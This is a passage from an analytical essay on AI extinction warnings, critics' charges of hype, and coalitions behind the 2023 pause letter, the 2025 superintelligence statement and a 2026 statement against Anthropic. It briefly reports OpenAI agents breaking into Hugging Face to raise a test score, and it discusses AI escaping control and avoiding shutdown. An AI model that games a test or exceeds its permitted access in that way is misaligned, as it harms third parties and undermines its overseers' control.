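Besides the surveys in which many academic researchers give extinction at least a 10% chance, Alexander relies on people who risked or gave up money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who he says were not affiliated with a major AI company. This is wrong about Hinton, who worked at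 Google for a decade before resigning in 2023, as Alexander himself mentions. But Hinton resigned to speak more freely, so he is still poor evidence for a corporate plot.

Alexander's evidence about company leaders is stronger. In October 2013, when Dario Amodei did not work in the technology industry, he joined Yudkowsky and others in a debate about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity, the record of which runs to 62 pages. In a 2017 podcast he worried that competition would make companies careless and hoped they could learn to cooperate, which is also the theme of his 2026 essay. Gebru's own recollection supports Alexander too. She told Duran that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk why he feared AI more than climate change, and he answered that AI could kill everyone.

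Alexander showed that the warnings did not begin as a plan to sell chatbots. But a sincere warning can still raise a company's value, and not all the critics accuse the companies of lying. Bender and Hanna write that some of the people selling AI seem to believe their own marketing. After Coxon's resignation, Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and "a PR game" in a post that Phillips quotes. In his Jacobin article, he grants that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but he thinks the fear gives them a justification for building AI before someone worse does. Gebru makes the same point about the "good guys". This is a fair criticism of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it doesn't apply to halt advocates, who want nobody, including people they trust, to build superintelligence.

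Philip Ball, a science writer (not the Dean Ball who debated Tegmark), is more interested in who counts as an expert than in motives. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists hardly questioned Coxon and Hubinger because they assumed that the people who make the technology know best. He thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate, helped by a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. He is right that someone can be good at training a model without being good at predicting the future of humanity. But some people who give these warnings work outside the industry, and the arguments need an answer whoever makes them.

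A dishonest motive would not show that a warning was false. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous, and believes that executives would say so whether or not it were true. A warning from an executive should leave that estimate at 10%. If an independent scientist is three times as likely to give a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, a warning from that scientist should raise the estimate to 25%. So suspicion is a good reason to ignore the executives' warnings and listen to people with less to gain.

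People can also profit from reassuring others about AI. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who wanted people to concentrate on current problems with AI. Clegg's job doesn't disprove the critics' argument about distraction, because a financial interest in a claim doesn't make it false.

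Phillips makes a similar point from the left. He admits that the suspicion of hype is understandable after expensive enthusiasms such as cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and after false alarms about nanotechnology and the Large Hadron Collider. But he writes that the moral of the boy who cried wolf is not that wolves don't exist. He cites a warning from Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, that AI could endanger the banking system. Bailey has no AI product to sell, and people can take his warning seriously without believing that AI will cause human extinction. Phillips's argument gives doubters a reason to examine the evidence about each danger separately, but it doesn't establish that AGI is coming, since Bailey's warning is about banks.

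Seymour does have an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He says a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, since it is a fixed function that runs whenever somebody uses it. Researchers may describe its behaviour as if it had goals, but he thinks they are wrong to treat those goals as real causes that could produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. This is a good reason to doubt some stories about rogue AI. However, a guided missile has no internal goals either, and it still endangers people near its target. OpenAI's agents pursued a high test score by breaking into another company, whether or not they wanted anything. Seymour would need to show that a machine without internal goals can't behave as if it had dangerous ones.

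### What the critics want instead

Most of these critics want governments to use the laws they already have. Gebru wants AI companies to be as liable as anyone else for the harm their products do, and Wimbish and Dayen ask why politicians should panic when existing laws are enough. Bender and Hanna want lawmakers to stop talking about "AI" and ask exactly what a company proposes to automate. It would have been useful to ask this before the Detroit police bought face-recognition software. None of these proposals requires anyone to believe AGI is achievable, or suggests to investors that it is near.

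Liability has a serious weakness even for someone concerned only about present harms, because people usually have to be hurt before they can sue. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, made this objection to the Meta settlement, telling Democracy Now! that the harms had already led to suicides and that governments can't rely on fines and lawsuits afterwards but need "rules of the road". Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A start-up worth $50 million has no more to lose from causing $10 billion of damage than from causing $50 million. A doubter can therefore want rules that apply before any damage occurs, and some may be prohibitions.

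### Wording a demand without endorsing the hype

A doubter who wants to forbid something can avoid most of these problems by choosing the words carefully:

| Wording | What listeners may conclude | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "Ban superintelligence before it arrives" | It is about to arrive | "Stop companies from trying to build superintelligence, whether or not they can" |
| "AI could kill us all" | The products are immensely powerful | "These companies say their work could kill us all, and they carry on" |
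| "Rogue AI attacked Hugging Face" | Nobody at OpenAI was responsible | "OpenAI ran a test so badly that its agents broke into Hugging Face" |
| "Only responsible companies should build AGI" | The leading firms deserve a privilege | "The same limit should apply to every company" |

The left-wing magazine Current Affairs offers a good example in *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. The title's demand depends on what the builders believe, and the introduction says AI risks catastrophic harm "whether or not it will bring about our extinction". A reader can agree with both without expecting superintelligence.

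Newspapers easily drop conditions like these. A campaigner who says "stop companies from trying to build superintelligence, whether or not they can" may see the headline "Campaigners demand superintelligence ban".

The safest wording doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. For example, a doubter could demand that an outside inspector approve the containment before a company tests any model that can break into other people's computers, and that the company pay for any damage if the model gets out. The July break-in shows that such models exist, so the demand doesn't exaggerate what AI can do. It also holds the company responsible. A government could pay for the inspections so that the rule doesn't favour large firms.

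A company could obey this rule and still try to build AGI, so doubters who oppose the attempt itself would need to add a second demand, such as a limit on the size of data centres.

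## How far people with opposed beliefs can support one demand

A limit on the size of data centres could appeal both to someone who objects to their electricity use and to someone who fears what companies will train in them. The two could campaign together without discussing whether AGI is possible. They might not notice their disagreement until a company proposed a very large data centre that ran entirely on its own solar panels, which would address the first person's objection but not the second's.

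### Agreeing on what to do but not why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "incompletely theorized agreement" in the 1990s for agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. One of his examples is protecting endangered species. Some supporters think people have duties to nature, some want to keep ecosystems stable, and some hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine, but they can all vote for the same law. Similarly, judges often agree on who should win a case without agreeing on a general theory of justice.

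The philosopher John Rawls had already described an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles of justice for their own reasons. A Christian might support religious freedom because they believe forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because they believe governments should not judge religious questions. Rawls was concerned with the basic principles of a whole society, whereas Sunstein's agreements usually concern a particular decision and leave the principles aside.

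Rawls also expected more loyalty. He contrasted his consensus with a modus vivendi, which is like a treaty that either of two hostile countries would break if it became strong enough. People in an overlapping consensus think the shared principles are right, so they would keep to them even if their own group came to power. Sunstein's agreements don't require that commitment, so the person who hoped for a medicine may lose interest in the plant once a chemist can make the drug without it.

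People who want AGI stopped disagree about whether it could ever exist, which is a question of fact. News about AI can therefore end their agreement that it should be stopped, even if nobody's values have changed. Supporters of a law on endangered species, by contrast, all believe that the species exists.

### Stix and Maas's proposal

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed using Sunstein's idea in AI policy, where they saw a divide between researchers with "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. The divide was real. Häggström recounts that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022, had assumed that AI ethics and AI safety were much the same thing until he learned that the two communities "despise each other".

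Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas thought that people exaggerated the differences and that policymakers would pay more attention to a united field. They recommended setting a theoretical disagreement aside if nobody was likely to resolve it soon and a practical problem was urgent.

Stix and Maas draw their evidence from earlier technologies. In 2003 two leading figures in nanotechnology, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, quarrelled in public about whether anyone could build machines that assemble objects molecule by molecule. Stix and Maas think that because of such divisions, the field missed a chance to involve politicians in developing the technology responsibly. By contrast, scientists who opposed missile-defence systems in the 1950s and 1960s largely agreed on what they wanted governments to do. They helped bring about the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited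 such systems.

The missile-defence case is also a precedent for opposing AGI while denying that it is achievable, though Stix and Maas don't use it that way. In 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin argued that cheap decoys could defeat the system the United States was planning, and that building it would still speed up the arms race. The Soviet Union could not be sure the system would fail, so it would build more missiles. The claims that the system wouldn't work and that nobody should build it were thus compatible, and together they supported a treaty. But the treaty could limit launchers and radars, which are much easier to define and count than steps towards AGI.

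Stix and Maas suggest cooperating on four subjects: the publication of research that criminals could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and hidden systems that steer what people see and value. They want policies that don't assume further advances in AI but won't become obsolete if they come. A rule on disinformation could meet that standard. A ban on superintelligence is a harder case than any of theirs, because it fails the standard by having nothing to prevent unless AI advances a great deal.

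Stix and Maas admit that these agreements can be "brittle", because people who have never compared their reasons don't know which question will divide them. Such an agreement is also only a "stopgap", because people eventually need to have the argument they postponed, and a hasty deal on one policy may keep them from finding a better one. Stix and Maas think the worst result would be agreement on a vague principle, such as that developers should be responsible, which commits nobody to anything and discourages further debate.

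### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper whose title compares language models to parrots that repeat words without understanding them. Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, the paper's listed authors, published a hostile reply within days.

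They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people recognize synthetic media, and noted that they had proposed these themselves, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds overshadowed the good ideas. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* instead proposes that regulators concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

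They also objected to the organization behind the letter. *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023) quotes them as saying they were not surprised that the letter came from a longtermist group, meaning one that gives great moral weight to the distant future, but were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and so promoted a story that benefited the institute's supporters. She added that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

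The institute could have answered Mitchell's complaint about GPT-4 by naming an amount of computing power. Changing the pause would not have met her complaint about the letter's assumptions, because signing would still have meant endorsing them. The letter included too much of its own reasoning to work as an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same demand for different reasons.

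Gary Marcus signed the pause letter even though he thought the risks from AI were "maybe not literally existential". He was worried about systems "that we don't have very good control over", Taipei Times (2023) reports. Two months later he did not sign a much shorter statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, dismissed that warning as "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. Marcus's choices make sense if he cared more about the action than the argument, since he wanted what the pause letter proposed but did not hold the belief that made up almost all of the extinction statement.

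### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute tried again on October 22, 2025, with a one-sentence statement. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" at least until scientists broadly agreed that companies would develop it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported it. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) describes the unusual mix of signatories. According to the institute, more than 15,000 people had signed by that evening.

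The sentence gives no reason for the ban, so signers could supply their own. Hardin (2026) collects some of these reasons in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The actor Stephen Fry feared a power that people could neither understand nor control. Another actor, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, complained about AI that harms children, fills people's time with rubbish and earns fortunes from advertising. He said this was what the companies meant by "superintelligence". An AI-ethics critic could have said much the same.

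The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists 15 staff members at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the statement's signatories, but none of those companies' leaders. It also lists Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese developer z.AI. Signing does not oblige an executive to stop building models unless others do, so Zhang could consistently support a ban that applies to everyone while continuing to build them.

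Among the signers named in the institute's announcement, the economist Daron Acemoğlu comes closest to a doubter. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years. But a person can doubt the size and speed of AI's effects and still think superintelligence is possible, so his signature does not show that the text can attract people who think superintelligence is impossible or meaningless.

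Some prominent critics of AGI were moving in the opposite direction. In November 2025, Gebru wrote that both utopian and dystopian stories about "super intelligence", which she called non-existent, were marketing (Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Slams AI 'Superintelligence' Marketing* (2025)). She was not replying to the statement, but her objection would apply to it. In May 2026, Bender and Hanna used an episode of their podcast to mock Bernie Sanders's "descent into doomerism" after he hosted a panel on existential risk with Max Tegmark (*Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026)). Sanders agrees with them about much else, including their distrust of large technology companies, so they were objecting to his reasons.

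The signers disagree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" and not a temporary pause. Yoshua Bengio described what researchers must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence", while the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore thought creating it would be immoral and completely unnecessary. People with views this different can support the same one-sentence statement as long as nobody has to apply it.

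### The 2026 statement against Anthropic

The coalition that formed in November 2026 was even broader. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using safety as a brand. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to gain power.

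The signers come from nearly every side of the argument about AGI:

- Steven Pinker, who dismisses most stories of AI catastrophe, and Gary Marcus, who doubts that language models will lead to AGI.
- Émile P. Torres, who wrote the untestability paper with Gebru, and Rumman Chowdhury, who has long worked on AI ethics.
- Halt advocates, including Nate Soares, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and the leaders of the campaign group PauseAI.
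- Guillaume Verdon, who uses the name Beff Jezos and founded e/acc, a movement that wants people to build AI as fast as possible.

Bender, Hanna and Gebru were not on the list at its launch. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). More than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

The wording made this possible. The text attributes the warning about AI escaping control to Anthropic, so Pinker could sign without believing it. He only had to accept that a company issuing such a warning should not race ahead. The text also accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which people can interpret differently. The center complains that the company tried to weaken safety bills, while an accelerationist such as Verdon may think of rules that burden smaller competitors.

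Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has criticized Anthropic on different grounds. She thinks it has always paid too much attention to distant catastrophes and too little to harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors (AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). Soares could agree with her that Anthropic is unsafe, but if the company asked them what to change, their answers would conflict.

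The statement was easy to agree on partly because it prohibits nothing. It also seems to have had little immediate effect. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest share offering ever.

| | March 2023 | October 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Pause training | Prohibit development | Reject Anthropic's attempt to gain power |
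| What it would stop | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Superintelligence | Nothing specific |
| Who should act | AI laboratories | Not stated | Not stated |
| When it ends | After six months or more | Not before scientific consensus and public support | Not applicable |
| Doubters or critics of AGI who signed | Marcus | Acemoğlu | Pinker, Marcus, Torres |

The comparison suggests that a shared opponent unites people more easily than a shared policy. But three texts are too few to prove a general rule, and Anthropic had made enemies of its own by 2026.

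### What, who and when

A coalition that wants a law has to decide what the law forbids, who enforces it and when it ends. The two camps would usually disagree about what to forbid. A limit on computing power set just above today's largest models would suit someone who fears the next generation of AI, but it would leave every present chatbot on sale. A ban on face recognition by the police would please Bender but do nothing about superintelligence. The camps could pass both laws by trading votes, without agreeing on either.

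Enforcement may divide them more sharply. The 2023 letter relied first on AI companies to stop voluntarily, but AI-ethics critics have little trust in those companies. Gebru would rather have existing agencies enforce existing laws. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement and would make it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms. Critics who have spent years demanding openness from AI companies are unlikely to welcome that secrecy. The Sanders–Casar bill assigns enforcement to a new federal department, but some supporters of a ban on superintelligence dislike large federal agencies.

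The 2025 statement's two conditions for lifting the ban, scientific agreement on safety and public approval, suit some opponents of AGI better than others. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible might accept them, because scientists should never agree that something impossible will be done safely, and the ban would last forever. Gebru and Torres hold that nobody can show a system without a defined task to be safe, so they too might expect the ban to be permanent. The conditions are a problem for someone who would reject even safe superintelligence, for instance because it would make human work worthless. If researchers found a reliable method of control and most voters approved, that person could no longer cite the statement as a reason to continue the ban.

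Strictly speaking, "not lifted before" sets only minimum conditions for lifting the ban, so the ban could continue after they are met. But the wording still implies that superintelligence would be acceptable if it were safe and popular, and someone who thinks nobody should ever build it has to reject that.

That person might still support the ban for tactical reasons. In January 2000 Governor George Ryan of Illinois, who then supported the death penalty, halted executions because courts had cleared 13 people on the state's death row. He would lift the halt only when he was sure that the state would not execute an innocent person. Opponents of all executions could support the halt while rejecting that condition, and in 2011 the state abolished the death penalty. An opponent of AGI might hope that the ban would also become permanent. The risk is that the condition is met after the opponent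 has spent years telling voters that safety was what mattered.

People could also dispute whether the second condition has been met. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark concluded that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because someone can want both regulation and their country to win the race. A company that wanted to end the ban could interpret a poll just as generously in its own favour.

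### The advice to leave other issues out

*Keep the Coalition Large*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, advises opponents of superintelligence not to campaign against AI in general. Some people had suggested also opposing AI art or robotic weapons to simplify the message. The article recommends welcoming people with any view on those subjects, self-driving cars or AI in schools, and asking them to agree only about superintelligence. It says people who care about other AI issues should work on them separately, because "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity".

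There is a sound practical argument for limiting a coalition to one demand. Suppose 1,000 people want to ban superintelligence, and the organizers add three more demands. If 80% of the members accept each new demand, independently of their views on the others, only 512 will accept all three (1,000 × 0.8³). The additions would have to attract 488 new people just to keep the coalition the same size. They might, because they could appeal to groups such as illustrators and teachers, who outnumber people who campaign about superintelligence. But many of the newcomers would have joined for the added demands, and might accept a compromise that dropped the ban on superintelligence.

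AI-ethics critics can fairly answer that the advice leaves out their reasons but keeps those of the halt advocates. The advice is for everyone who agrees that humanity should not go extinct to cooperate, but a critic who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy doesn't believe AI could cause extinction. Such a critic might oppose the companies because of data workers' pay or artists' rights, which the advice leaves to other campaigns. The critic would be supporting a demand whose stated purpose is to prevent something the critic thinks can't happen, and could reasonably worry about spreading criti-hype.

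The advice also relies on a doubtful comparison with the Cold War. Western and Communist governments cooperated to avoid a nuclear war, for example by setting up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, even though each saw the other as a terrible threat. But both knew that nuclear weapons worked. They agreed about the danger despite their different values, whereas opponents of AGI do not agree about the danger.

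A joint demand could leave out its supporters' reasons. A demand that no company train a model above a certain size need not mention extinction, and each group could explain its support on its own website. Alternatively, the demand could include several reasons. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which objects to replacing people and to concentrating power in unaccountable institutions, and defends human dignity and liberty. An AI-ethics critic could find more to agree with there than in the 2025 statement. But the more concerns a text covers, the more it risks the vague consensus that Stix and Maas warn about.

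### Four events that could split a coalition

Suppose four people support a ban worded like the 2025 statement. One is a halt advocate who fears losing control of AI. Another thinks AGI is impossible and wants to stop the harm done by trying to build it. A third rejects AGI as a goal even if it is safe, and the last thinks AGI is unlikely but sees the ban as insurance. The table gives my best guess at what each would do if circumstances changed.

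| Event | Fears loss of control | Opposes harms of the attempt | Rejects the goal | Wants insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company declares that it has AGI | Stays | Stays, disputing the claim | Stays | Stays, with more conviction if the claim is credible |
| Investment collapses | Stays | Probably leaves | Stays | Could go either way |
| Scientists widely accept a safety method | Probably leaves | Stays | Stays | Probably leaves |
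| Firms rename their goal | Stays | Stays | Stays, unless the firms' aims change too | Stays |

There is already some evidence of how the two groups respond to a declaration of AGI. When Jensen Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, the critics rejected the claim and the halt advocates kept campaigning. In November the head of Meta said that superintelligence "is arriving", and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported more calls for a halt. A declaration that the critics accepted would be a greater test, because they would have to give up the argument that the companies are wasting money on a fantasy, though not their complaints about how the companies treat people.

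The coalition might lose more of its ordinary supporters. If a system that everyone called AGI worked in offices for a year without a disaster, many people would conclude that the warnings had been wrong. Halt advocates would reply that they had been warning about superintelligence. That reply will be more convincing if they have distinguished the two terms from the start.

A collapse in investment would remove much of what the second person objects to, because companies would cancel data centres and data-labelling contracts. That person might then care more about preventing a government bailout. The halt advocate would have reason to keep campaigning, since the chips and the published methods would still exist and somebody could buy a bankrupt company's data centre cheaply. A ban would also be easier to achieve, with fewer projects to stop and weaker companies to oppose it. But lawmakers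 would probably have lost interest by then, and few people might still be asking for a ban.

Broad acceptance of a safety method would divide the ban's supporters the most. Someone who agrees with Bengio about safely advancing towards superintelligence would want to end the ban, while someone who agrees with Moore that creating superintelligence is immoral would want to keep the ban. Aguirre might side with Moore for a while, because he also worries about concentrated power. The halt advocates could also split. If 90% of AI researchers trusted the method, the other 10% might include most of the people who had campaigned for the ban, and the statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus.

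If companies stopped calling their goal "AGI", the change would matter least to people who object to what the companies do. It would matter more if the coalition had asked companies only to give up "AGI", because they could then comply by dropping the word. Members who mainly disliked the hype might be satisfied, while those who wanted a halt would have gained nothing. Organizers could identify this split in advance by asking members whether they would still want a ban if the companies never mentioned AGI again.

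A narrower rule, such as requiring outside inspection before a company tests models that can hack, would be less affected by these events. It would apply whether or not anyone declared AGI or gave it a new name. After a collapse in investment, it would still apply to the remaining companies, and a good safety method would make it easier to obey. All four people could support it as long as such models existed, but the halt advocate and the person who rejects the goal would also want a ban.
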